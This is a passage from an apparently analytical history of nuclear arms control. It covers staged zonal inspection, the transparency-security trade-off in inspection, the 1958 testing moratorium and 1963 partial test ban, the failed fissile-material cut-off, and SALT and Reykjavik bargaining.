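|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1,000 | 15 percent | 3 of 12 | 75 percent |
| C | 500 | 30 percent | 6 of 12 | 50 percent |
| D | 250 | 60 percent | 9 of 12 | 25 percent |
| E | Fewer | Over 60 percent | 12 of 12 | None |

Multiplying the advantage by the chance of keeping it gives about 11 percent at the end of Stage B, 15 percent at the end of Stages C and D, and zero at the end of Stage E. Under these assumptions, the process is most dangerous in the middle. Spreading the missiles over three zones would make the violator's position worse, because the first three inspections would then have a 62 percent chance of finding some of them.

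The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected in December 1961 that states would have their best opportunities to cheat early, when they could organise secret arms programmes and inspections would not yet be fully effective. They were probably right about when a state would start to cheat. Missiles hidden before the first declaration would give a modest advantage in Stage B but a much larger one later. To counter this, the plan relied on the violator having to keep its secret for years as more zones opened. That safeguard is weaker if the violator can leave the agreement before inspectors reach the zone where the missiles are hidden.

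The Chiefs also described ways around the zones. The Soviet Union could keep extra rockets in the open, say they were for exploring space, and store the warheads in secret nearby. It could also place missiles in China, which would not be open to inspection at that stage.

The Chiefs also thought the scheme would be more intrusive than its designers intended. To stop a state from moving weapons between zones, inspectors might have to watch airfields, ports and highway centres across the country, and the Chiefs doubted that Moscow would allow it. Similarly, the State Department's *Report of the Inspection Study Group* found that a related plan to disarm one zone at a time would need far more inspectors for watching transport than for any other task. A scheme that at first searches only a twelfth of the country may therefore still need inspectors almost everywhere.

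### The Soviet objection

Soviet leaders objected to inspection that came before disarmament. Kokeyev and Androsov (1990), two Soviet foreign ministry officials, explained in *Verification* that the military balance did not favour their country in the 1950s and 1960s. Moscow did not want inspectors to collect intelligence on its weapons while no disarmament was taking place. It rejected Eisenhower's 1955 "open skies" plan, which would have let the United States and the Soviet Union fly over each other's territory, because the United States could have used the information to aim its weapons more accurately. The United States had many more nuclear weapons, so it might then have been able to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike.

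In 1959 Khrushchev proposed matching the amount of inspection to the amount of disarmament. Inspectors would have free access to everything only when disarmament was complete, after about four years. He took the same position with McCloy in July 1961, according to the summary of the Wilson Center's *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961).

American officials took the military worry seriously. A secret paper prepared for Foster's agency in 1963, which Coe and Vaynman cite, said that access to Soviet territory might reveal more targets and make an attack on Soviet weapons more effective. The United States had once been more reluctant than the Soviet Union to accept inspections. In the 1920s the American government told its negotiators that it would not tolerate inspection by foreigners, while in 1928 the Soviet government proposed international inspections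 in cases where there was good reason to suspect a violation.

Moscow did accept inspection where it had little to hide. It agreed to on-site inspections in Antarctica in 1959 and later agreed to open any stations on the Moon to other countries' representatives. This suggests that Moscow objected more to exposing military secrets than to inspection itself.

The Soviet order had a serious weakness, because it postponed the fullest inspection until the cuts were over, and hidden missiles become more valuable as the cuts proceed. The cuts also do not necessarily make inspection less dangerous. After a 75 percent cut, an attacker needs to find only 250 missiles instead of 1,000, so each location may become more sensitive. That danger would disappear only when the other side had no weapons left to attack with.

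Kokeyev and Androsov defend their government's early caution but call it an anachronism once the Soviet Union had reached nuclear parity around 1970. By then, they write, distrust had become a lasting bias against on-site inspection. They also accuse the West of using verification as a pretext for delay. Coe and Vaynman offer some support for this in their appendix, where they write that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe at home, because it was confident that Moscow would refuse.

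### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman combine the American and Soviet worries in one model, in which one state may arm in secret while a second monitors it. For an agreement to work, monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating that the first state is deterred from trying. It must also not reveal so much that the second state would rather exploit the information, in a war or an arms race, than keep the agreement.

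For an agreement without inspectors, the first requirement is:

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

Here *k* is the cost of a secret arms programme for one period and *λ* is its chance of success in that period. *G* is what success would be worth to the cheating state, compared with what it gets if the agreement ends. *S* is what the two states save by having an agreement, *τ* is the chance of detecting a programme that has not yet succeeded, and *δ* is the weight given to the next period. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. The left side is the most the cheating state can expect to lose, because the other state can end the agreement once the programme succeeds or is detected.

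If *k* is 0.1, *λ* is 0.1, *δ* is 0.9 and *S* is 0.5, raising *G* from 4 to 5 raises the minimum chance of detection required from 53 to 75 percent. This is why Coe and Vaynman expect a limit of zero nuclear weapons to need closer monitoring than a limit of 100, since a few secret weapons change the balance more when the other state has none.

Soviet diplomats in the 1920s argued that complete disarmament would be easier to verify than partial disarmament. They were right that inspectors would not have to count weapons, because under a complete ban any weapon is a violation. But inspectors would also have to be more certain of finding any weapon that remained.

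The model implies that if monitoring revealed nothing militarily useful, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the watched state could allow more access until cheating was no longer worthwhile. This result assumes that enough access makes detection certain. The Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted this for nuclear warheads, and said in 1961 that nobody had yet designed an inspection system that could reliably find hidden ones.

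Inspection is riskier when the banned activity is small, easy to disguise, or located near other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a cut-off of fissile material production with a ban on turning the material into bombs. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants. A state could assemble bombs quickly on ordinary military bases, so inspectors would need access to many more places that have nothing to do with the ban. *Dual Use Deception* points out that many military drones look the same as civilian ones, whereas a battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship. AI chips would raise the same difficulty as drones.

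### Britain, Iraq and the missiles in Europe

Some of Coe and Vaynman's best evidence comes from British records of the early 1930s. The Admiralty opposed inspection because it would have revealed that some stocks of war material were dangerously low. Britain had promised to help protect France from German attack, and ministers feared that the French would see how little the promise was worth. Britain was not hiding forbidden weapons, so its refusal did not mean that it intended to cheat.

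Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is a more disputed case. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, who wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security service that had concealed the weapons and protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discussed whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

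Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 without this trade-off, which is more than the evidence can establish. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that both further revelations about past programmes and continued denial made the lifting of sanctions unlikely. Iraq's leaders also had trouble controlling their subordinates. Safer inspections might not have solved either problem.

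The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can reduce the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, but officials later realised that Soviet inspectors would gain the same access to American factories. The two governments settled on more limited inspections, including permanent monitoring at one production site in each country. Workers at the Soviet site made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, which had identical first stages. American engineers designed a sensor that could measure the second stage inside its canister, so inspectors could identify the missile without seeing its other details.

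Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the risk. In 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev objected that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning the poor state of Soviet divisions, but the politicians overruled him. The trade-off is hard to predict because new leaders may accept access their predecessors thought too dangerous.

Better monitoring technology does not always make an arms control agreement easier to reach. Satellites made SALT I easier to verify than the freeze on missile numbers that Washington proposed in 1964, although Moscow also opposed the freeze because it had fewer missiles. But *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that a government can use the same information to check an agreement and to gain a military advantage. More detailed information about a country's missile bases can therefore make that country less willing to sign.

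### Putting inspection and limits in order

A plan can therefore begin with a modest cut that satellites and inspectors at factories and destruction sites can check. The parties should not move on to a deep cut just because those checks went well, since inspectors need a working method for checking retained forces before the parties destroy most of their missiles.

McCloy's opening text of June 1961 included part of this safeguard. It required the parties to agree, before a new stage began, on any additional verification that stage needed.

 

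An agreed method may still fail in practice, so the U.S. State Department's wording would have been safer if it had also required a successful trial, perhaps in a few zones where a state has little else to hide.

The order in which inspectors learn things also matters. In 1951 the CIA recommended keeping some technical information out of inspections, and Coe and Vaynman quote its concern about "premature disclosure in an earlier phase of information reserved for a later phase". A state could first reveal totals, then the contents of selected zones, and only later the details of its most sensitive sites. By the time of each disclosure, the other side would have given up some of its ability to exploit it, although the remaining weapons would still need protection from a surprise attack.

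In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union put verification first in their talks on nuclear testing. In 1974 and 1976 they had signed treaties limiting the size of underground explosions, but they had not ratified them. Their joint statement, which Kokeyev and Androsov quote, made better verification of those treaties the first step, followed by ratification and then talks on further limits. The Soviet Union could accept inspection before new limits partly because the inspectors would be checking limits in treaties it had already signed.

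## What happened after the nuclear test ban was separated from disarmament?

In August 1958, Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear tests without waiting for a cut-off. The Joint Chiefs had warned that a pause in testing would become permanent and that the cut-off could be lost. The pause instead lasted less than three years. A 1963 treaty then banned all tests except those underground, and a 1996 treaty banned those too but has never entered into force. Governments have still not agreed on a cut-off.

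### The moratorium, 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in late 1958, without a treaty or inspectors. Eisenhower's end date for the American pause passed in October 1959, but the United States was still not testing when Kennedy took office in January 1961.

In June 1961 McNamara drafted a letter urging Kennedy to decide soon on preparations for new tests, because the country could not continue indefinitely under an uncontrolled moratorium. In July, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff history, a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky reported that no proposed test was urgent enough to make a reasonable delay critical. The panel expected the United States to keep its technological lead for some time if neither side tested, but probably to lose it fairly soon if both did. Secret underground tests might put the Soviet Union ahead in some areas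 within three or four years, but a programme large enough to do that would be easier to detect. The Chiefs saw a "strong possibility" that Moscow was already testing in secret, though the CIA had no evidence of it.

On 30 August Moscow announced that it would resume testing in the atmosphere. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, after the third Soviet explosion. American atmospheric tests did not begin until April 1962, after the Soviet Union had completed a series of at least 45 explosions. The US government had disbanded its testing organisation in 1958, against the Joint Chiefs' advice, and the company that made cables for the test sites had stopped producing them.

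The Chiefs were therefore wrong that a halt would be permanent, but they had a point about how hard it would be for Washington to end one. Neither Eisenhower nor Kennedy resumed testing for almost two years after Eisenhower's end date. Doing so risked blame from world opinion until Moscow tested first. The Chiefs had also feared secret Soviet testing, but that turned out to matter less than secret preparation for an open test series, which Moscow must have begun well before announcing it.

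### A treaty without inspectors

In August 1962 the United States and Britain offered Moscow two draft treaties. One banned all tests and required on-site inspections by international teams. The other allowed underground tests and required no inspections. ACDA's official history, *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (1968), explains the difference. American scientists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake by its seismic signal, so Washington wanted inspectors to visit some of the doubtful sites. The Soviet Union maintained that each country's own instruments were enough.

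The two sides came closer after the Cuban missile crisis. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year and three automatic seismic stations. Kennedy replied that he needed eight to ten inspections. In February 1963 he decided to accept no fewer than six, and on 1 April the Western governments proposed seven inspections and seven stations. The Soviet negotiators would not accept more than three inspections.

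McNamara would accept an imperfect comprehensive ban because he thought it would preserve the American lead in nuclear technology. He believed the Soviet Union could not gain enough by cheating to endanger the United States. The Joint Chiefs disagreed, and in June they told the Senate that they opposed a comprehensive treaty.

Khrushchev ended this part of the dispute on 2 July by offering a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water that required no on-site inspection. Harriman and Lord Hailsham, the British minister for science, negotiated the treaty in Moscow between 15 and 25 July. Soviet negotiators quickly ruled out a full ban, dropped their demand for a non-aggression pact and agreed that any party could withdraw on three months' notice. The three governments signed on 5 August.

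Unlike the test halt that Stassen proposed in 1957, the 1963 treaty had no inspectors, because both sides could detect the banned tests from a distance. Leaving out inspection made agreement possible, but it also meant that nobody got practice at inspecting for a harder stage.

### The Chiefs change sides

On 16 July, with the negotiators already in Moscow, the Chiefs approved a paper saying that only "overriding" non-military considerations could justify the treaty. Less than four weeks later they endorsed the treaty. Kennedy had asked them to consider more than military factors, and they had questioned the heads of the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission and the weapons laboratories. Most of the answers reassured them. They now called Soviet cheating "a relatively minor factor" and worried more that Moscow might suddenly withdraw and start another series of atmospheric tests, much as it had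 in 1961.

The Chiefs attached four safeguards to their support. The United States would conduct "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests, maintain modern laboratories, keep its atmospheric test sites ready and improve its ability to detect foreign tests. Kennedy assured congressional leaders on all four, and on 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

Kennedy had in effect negotiated a package with his own armed services instead of with Moscow. The treaty allowed underground testing but did not require it. After Kennedy's assurances, however, a president who wanted to stop testing would have had to abandon a promise that had helped win military and Senate support. The safeguard on laboratories protected weapons designers, who had reason to ask for more tests. Readiness to resume atmospheric testing guarded against another delay like the one of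 1961–62.

This bargain made the next stage harder because it gave American officials a standing commitment to the tests that a full ban would end. But better detection would make a full ban easier to verify.

### The tests move underground

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's table *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006* gives annual figures. Before the moratorium, the three powers conducted almost all their tests in the atmosphere. The atmospheric figures below include a few underwater explosions.

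| Year | United States, atmospheric | United States, underground | Soviet Union, atmospheric | Britain, atmospheric | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 15 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| 1952 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| 1953 | 11 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 18 |
| 1954 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| 1955 | 17 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 24 |
| 1956 | 18 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 33 |

Only two of these 120 tests were underground. The pace of atmospheric testing was much faster just before the treaty. The United States carried out 36 explosions in its two Pacific series of 1962, and the Soviet Union set off about 30 of its own during the second series alone.

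The totals for the whole nuclear age show where testing went. Figures for the first three countries below come from Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Testing Chronology*, and those for France and China come from its *Total Nuclear Testing Yields*.

| | Atmospheric or underwater | Underground |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 815 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 496 |
| Britain | 21 | 24 |
| France | 50 | 160 |
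| China | 23 | 22 |

From 1951 to 1956, the United States averaged about 13 atmospheric tests a year and the Soviet Union about five. From 1957 to its last test in 1992, the United States averaged about 23 underground tests a year. The Soviet Union averaged about 15 from 1957 to its last test in 1990. The underground averages include the years of the moratorium, so the usual pace was faster. Most of the underground tests took place after the treaty.

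The treaty stopped three governments from spreading fallout, which was a benefit regardless of what happened next. It did little to slow weapons development by the two largest powers. France and China did not sign it and went on to test in the atmosphere.

### From 1968 to the comprehensive ban

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, Article VI required all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. The treaty did not require any nuclear power to stop testing.

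In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty allowed most of the tests the laboratories wanted. It then stalled in the Senate. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* notes that critics there accused Moscow of exceeding the limit.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) came only after the Cold War had ended and the United States, Russia and Britain had stopped testing. The General Assembly endorsed it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to three. It bans every nuclear explosion, however small, and provides for on-site inspection.

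The treaty will enter into force only when 44 listed states have ratified it. *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a guide to the treaty by the Russian newspaper Kommersant, counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, but only 35 of the required 44. The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. Signatories still have a legal duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, as the Deep Cuts Commission points out.

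The inspection system has developed even though the treaty is not yet in force. More than 90 percent of the planned 337 monitoring facilities are in service, including 32 in Russia, which continues to send their data to Vienna. In *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty organisation, told Chernenko about an exercise in Namibia in which about 250 experts practised an on-site inspection. They cannot carry out a real one until the treaty takes effect.

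### The moratorium under strain in 2026

The largest nuclear powers have voluntarily refrained from nuclear testing since the 1990s. The last announced test was North Korea's sixth, in September 2017. It brought the world total to 2,058, according to Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*.

In October 2025 President Trump suggested that he would resume American tests "on an equal basis" (Kimball 2025). The following February an American official accused China of conducting a secret test on 22 June 2020 and muffling it to weaken its seismic signal. According to Batool's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control*, the treaty organisation said its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time. China denied the charge and called it a pretext. In AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026), another American official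 said the United States was ready to carry out low-yield tests. Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare* quotes Russia's representative in Vienna as saying that Moscow would have to respond if any country tested.

By September 2026 the United States had taken no active steps towards a nuclear test that year, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), although the association believed the White House was still exploring its options. On 30 September the NNSA, the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

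This dispute, like the one that divided negotiators in 1963, is about explosions too small to identify reliably from a distance. Inspections might help settle it, but the treaty that provides for them is not in force. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, suggested that the United States, Russia and China use radiation detectors to observe one another's permitted experiments. The Arms Control Association had supported a similar idea in 2005, when some governments thought it premature.

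Twining's prediction of a "permanent cessation" fits the period after 1992 better than the period after 1958. The United States has not tested for 34 years, although it has never ratified the full ban. But the threats of 2025 and 2026 to resume testing suggest that a government can still consider ending even a very long halt, particularly if it can accuse a rival of testing first.

### Did the partial ban remove the pressure for a full one?

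Fallout gave ordinary people a direct reason to oppose testing, and the 1963 treaty removed most of it. In Congress, demand for a test ban had already narrowed to the fallout problem. In May 1963 Senators Hubert Humphrey and Thomas Dodd, with 32 colleagues, called for a treaty against atmospheric and underwater tests, which they got two months later. The Joint Chiefs also expected the public mood to change, but they feared that "euphoria" would weaken support for Western defence rather than for disarmament.

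Governments without nuclear weapons kept pressing for a broader test ban. At Geneva in 1964, most non-aligned countries supported a ban on all underground tests large enough to identify by seismic monitoring alone. In June 1965 the United Nations Disarmament Commission condemned continued testing and called for a comprehensive agreement. The United States voted in favour, and the Soviet Union abstained because the resolution implied criticism of China.

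Officials in Washington also remained interested. McNamara still thought a full ban would benefit the United States, and the State Department expected India, Israel, Sweden, Japan and West Germany to accept one. In July 1965 Foster proposed a treaty with no fixed quota of inspections. If a state refused to explain a suspicious event and then refused an inspection, its accuser could withdraw. The Chiefs objected that the Soviet Union could change the military balance with tests too small to detect. They argued that a few inspections would not help because nobody would know where to send the inspectors.

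The strongest evidence that the partial treaty did harm is that the Soviet Union withdrew Khrushchev's offer of two or three inspections after signing the treaty, as ACDA records. Detection improved so much that by 1965 American experts thought three inspections a year would be as effective as seven would have been in 1963. Foster wanted the US government to consider accepting two or three if Moscow offered them again. If the offer had stayed open for two more years, the two sides might have settled their dispute over the number of inspections.

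That would still not have been enough for a treaty. The Chiefs objected that some tests would go undetected however many inspections there were. Moscow had also begun to retreat before it got the partial ban. Khrushchev ruled out on-site inspection in his July speech, and his negotiators would not discuss a full ban. In 1965 the Soviet representative rejected even technical talks on the subject and insisted that the obstacles were political.

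Without the 1963 treaty, public anger would probably have lasted longer, especially if the great powers had kept testing in the atmosphere. But they could have responded by moving the tests underground without an agreement. Kennedy had already promised in June that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. The disputes over inspection and small tests had also existed while public pressure was high, so a full ban in the 1960s was unlikely with or without the limited treaty. Poole concludes in the Joint Chiefs of Staff history that the limited treaty "did not pave the way for a comprehensive one", which is a weaker claim than saying it blocked one.

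### Did it make later treaties possible?

Kennedy hoped that a test ban would slow the spread of nuclear weapons. He feared that without one there might be ten or fifteen nuclear powers by 1975. But a country could still build a simple bomb without testing it in the atmosphere, and the treaty left it free to test underground.

The link between the 1963 test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty is plausible but weak. The three governments that signed in 1963 had shown they could conclude a nuclear agreement. Yet Foster's agency argued in 1965 that non-nuclear states would find a non-proliferation treaty easier to accept after a full test ban, because the nuclear powers would then be limiting themselves too. This suggests that the partial ban had not persuaded the non-nuclear states, though they signed in 1968 anyway, without a full ban. The idea of a non-proliferation pledge also did not depend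 on the test ban, since the Western package of August 1957 already included a promise not to transfer nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow both had reasons to keep other countries from acquiring the bomb and would probably have pursued such a treaty without the 1963 agreement, perhaps more slowly.

The 1974 threshold treaty owes more to the partial ban. When Foster proposed a threshold in 1965, his agency described it as taking the same approach as the partial ban, prohibiting whatever each side could detect for itself. He proposed a limit of seismic magnitude 4.5 and expected that seismic methods would fail to identify about nine events above it each year. The Chiefs complained that a threshold would let the Soviet Union catch up in small weapons while keeping its lead in large ones. A limit on underground explosions would have made little sense if atmospheric tests had still been legal,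 so something like the 1963 treaty had to come first.

The 1996 ban on all tests is less directly connected to the 1963 treaty. The earlier treaty kept a full ban on the agenda and left only underground testing to prohibit, but it created no inspectorate for later negotiators to build on. The end of the Cold War, the halt in testing and better monitoring explain the 1996 ban's timing more convincingly. Without the partial treaty, negotiators in the 1990s might have banned all tests at once, after three more decades of fallout.

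Poole thinks the political benefits of the 1963 treaty soon faded. He notes that nuclear weapons continued to spread, but that none of the dire consequences the Chiefs had predicted occurred. His assessment gives little support to the idea that one successful agreement creates momentum for the next, and even less to the idea that an early measure must leave one side dangerously exposed.

### Was the cut-off lost because testing had left the package?

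The Chiefs' warning about the cut-off came true, but their explanation is doubtful. *We can't go on the way we are* (Burr, 2010) traces the proposal through declassified American papers. Moscow rejected the cut-off in 1957, when accepting it would also have secured a halt in testing, and again after Washington had separated the two.

In February 1960 Eisenhower decided to offer the cut-off as a stand-alone measure. Secretary of State Christian Herter told the National Security Council that the United States had a ten-to-one advantage in fissile material, which an early halt would preserve. Gates and Twining opposed the offer because American air-defence and anti-missile weapons needed more material. Eisenhower overruled them. He wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and he expected inspection to give Americans wide access to Soviet territory. Khrushchev refused, saying a cut-off would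 not make nuclear war less likely.

The main difficulty was the American lead in fissile material. In July 1961 the Chiefs estimated that a cut-off in mid-1963 would leave the United States with three times as much material as the Soviet Union. They thought such a cut-off "would not be disadvantageous", provided an effective test ban accompanied it. In February 1964 the Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, asked Foster why Moscow should stop production when the United States had been producing material for five years longer.

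Foster replied that the United States would transfer more material to peaceful uses than it asked the Soviet Union to give up. By 1969 it was offering to transfer 60 units for every 40 Soviet units. If the United States had 300 units and the Soviet Union 100, transfers of 60 and 40 would leave them with 240 and 60, raising the American advantage from three to one to four to one. To keep the original ratio, the United States would have had to give up three units for every Soviet unit. A cut-off might have been more acceptable if the transfer had reduced the American advantage instead of increasing it.

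In June 1964, Washington seriously tried to present the measure on its own, and officials called it "separable". American delegates at Geneva published their first detailed verification plan. Inspectors would take measurements outside uranium enrichment plants, have full access to plutonium separation plants, and make a limited number of visits to suspected secret sites. The plan did not overcome the Soviet objection to the stockpiles. Britain also had doubts because it still depended on the United States for material.

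American interest in the cut-off declined as the Soviet stock grew. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed in 1968, Foster's agency wanted President Johnson to emphasise the cut-off at Geneva to show that Washington took Article VI seriously. Johnson did not approve the proposal, and the Chiefs now said they could not rule out significant harm because future weapons needs were too uncertain. Glenn Seaborg, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, later explained that the shrinking American lead had made a cut-off less attractive. At a National Security Council meeting in March 1969, Nixon said of the proposal, "let it rest there".

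The timing of a cut-off in the production of fissile material for weapons was wrong for one side or the other. The United States favoured a cut-off while it was far ahead, but the Soviet Union refused. When the Soviet Union caught up, the United States no longer saw much benefit. The Soviet Union proposed a cut-off itself in 1982, in the middle of an American arms build-up. The great powers later stopped production for reasons that had little to do with a treaty. The United States stopped making plutonium for weapons in 1988, mainly because of environmental problems, and the other four major nuclear powers announced or began to observe a halt during the 1990s.

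There was still no cut-off treaty. The Conference on Disarmament set up a committee to discuss one in 1995, but by 2010 Pakistan was blocking negotiations because it wanted to catch up with India. Pakistan's position was close to Tsarapkin's, although no one had asked it to trade a cut-off for a test ban.

After the partial ban of 1963, Washington could still have offered to end underground testing in return for a cut-off, because Moscow continued to call for a full test ban. This weakens the best argument for the Chiefs, which is that Moscow wanted a test ban and might eventually have accepted a cut-off to get one. The Chiefs' safeguards made the offer harder to make, because they committed the United States to continued tests. New designs may also have increased the demand for fissile material. The terms of the partial ban may therefore have hurt the prospects for a cut-off more than the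 decision to separate the two measures did.

If Washington had insisted on linking the test ban to a cut-off, the most likely result in the 1960s would have been neither. Even without the 1963 treaty, the Soviet stockpile would have been smaller than the American one, so Moscow would still have had a reason to refuse a cut-off. Burr attributes the failure to the two governments' military priorities and their changing views of who was ahead, and does not blame the separation of the test ban.

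## What do later arms negotiations show about splitting and linking?

The test ban of 1963 had no end date and did not commit its parties to a particular next step. Later negotiators set some early measures to expire after a few months or years, kept others easy to undo, and sometimes warned that an early agreement would not survive unless a later one followed. American negotiators tried most of these arrangements in talks with the Soviet Union, North Korea and Iran.

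### SALT: permanent limits on defences, temporary limits on missiles

On 26 May 1972 Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country to defend only two sites against incoming missiles, and it had no end date. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

Moscow had wanted a treaty on missile defences alone. Washington refused because the Soviet Union was adding missile launchers while the United States was not, and limits on American missile defences were the main thing Washington could offer in return for a halt. In May 1971 the two governments settled on a full treaty limiting defences and "certain measures" on offensive weapons. They would sign both at once, but only the treaty on defences would be permanent.

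Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, tried to strengthen the link. In a statement of 9 May 1972, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), he said that American "supreme interests could be jeopardized" if the two sides did not reach a more complete agreement on offensive arms within five years. He used the language of the withdrawal clause to give notice that the United States would then have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty. The Soviet delegation did not join in the statement.

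A country's threat to leave a treaty limiting missile defences is credible only if it wants to build them. The American missile defence programme survived in the Senate by a single vote in 1969, and the United States shut down its only site in 1976. The five years passed without a new agreement on offensive arms, but the United States stayed in the treaty. According to Fredsakademiet's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, the two governments agreed at their first review that the treaty had worked well and did not need amending.

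Waiting for a better bargain would have been risky for Washington, since Congress might have cancelled the defences before Moscow conceded anything in return. Critics could still complain that the United States had given up its defences without reducing the Soviet threat, as Henry Kissinger's office expected in its *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972).

The Interim Agreement left a larger gap because it limited launchers but not warheads, and it let both sides modernise their missiles. The United States had begun installing MIRVs in 1970. These are sets of warheads carried on one missile that can each hit a different target. Its 550 Minuteman III missiles carried three warheads each, or 1,650 in total.

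The freeze allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based launchers and 950 on submarines, and the United States 1,054 and 710. Poole, in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1973–1976*, explains that the Joint Chiefs had wanted equal numbers but accepted these largely because the United States was ahead in warheads. That lead was unlikely to last, because Soviet missiles could lift heavier loads and the Soviet Union began testing its own MIRVs in July 1973.

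The American MIRV programme was already under way before the freeze, so the freeze was not to blame for the rise in warheads. One purpose of MIRVs was to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The ABM Treaty removed most of that need, but the Pentagon had other military reasons for MIRVs, and deployment went ahead.

In March 1973 State Department officials suggested a two-year halt to flight tests of MIRVs still in development. The Joint Chiefs opposed it because they thought a halt would be hard to define and verify. They also feared that Congress would cancel the new Trident submarine if its missiles could not carry MIRVs. Nixon still approved an offer to freeze MIRVs. William Clements, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, wanted Moscow to accept equal totals of missiles and bombers first. He warned Kissinger that if American negotiators did not make this link at the start, it would be "very difficult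 to establish later".

The delegation offered the freeze without that condition, and in June Brezhnev said he had no intention of stopping MIRV development. Clements's link would hardly have changed his mind, because Washington wanted both equal totals and a MIRV freeze, and tying them together would have given Moscow nothing in return for either. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had already pointed out that a testing halt would hurt the Soviets most and that they were unlikely to accept it.

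The five-year limit had made the unequal launcher numbers easier for the Chiefs to accept. In March 1974 Moscow proposed extending the Interim Agreement to 1980. At the next meeting of the committee that prepared American positions, Kissinger told his Pentagon critics that the American lead in warheads had doubled during the agreement, and that the Pentagon, not the Russians, had chosen to build small missiles. Moorer answered that an extension would undermine the case the Chiefs had made for the agreement and cause trouble in Congress, and he wanted something in return for it.

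President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed in November 1974 on equal ceilings of 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. Brezhnev and Ford's successor, Jimmy Carter, did not sign the resulting treaty, SALT II, until June 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote. The Senate never approved the treaty, though both governments largely kept to its limits until the United States exceeded one of them in 1986. Both governments had also continued to observe the Interim Agreement after it expired in October 1977, so its expiry put little pressure on them to finish SALT II.

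The United States left the ABM Treaty, the permanent half of the 1972 bargain, in June 2002 after 30 years, according to Wikipedia's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*. It wanted defences against smaller states, and its reasons had little to do with Smith's deadline. The SALT record suggests that splitting the two subjects left Moscow free to add warheads, but it does not show that Moscow would have accepted tighter limits to get the ABM Treaty. Washington was also unwilling to give up its own MIRVs in 1972.

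### Medium-range missiles and the Reykjavik package

In October 1986 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to a much larger agreement at a summit in Reykjavik. They discussed halving strategic weapons and removing medium-range missiles from Europe. Gorbachev made both conditional on Reagan confining his Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for defences partly based in space, to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

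The Soviet package contained two kinds of link. Strategic missiles and SDI were militarily interdependent, because a defence that could not stop a full Soviet attack might stop the missiles left after deep cuts and an American first strike. Medium-range missiles in Europe were not so closely connected to SDI. Gorbachev had linked them to it mainly for bargaining leverage, and he could drop the link without much added danger.

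By February 1987 Gorbachev thought the Geneva talks were "coming to a dead end". At the Politburo meeting of 26 February, Gromyko, by then the Soviet head of state, suggested taking the SS-20 missiles out of the package, according to minutes in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987). He called this a step backwards but thought it might bring a partial agreement. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, had publicly argued for the same step that month. Sakharov doubted that SDI would ever work well enough to be worth holding up missile cuts.

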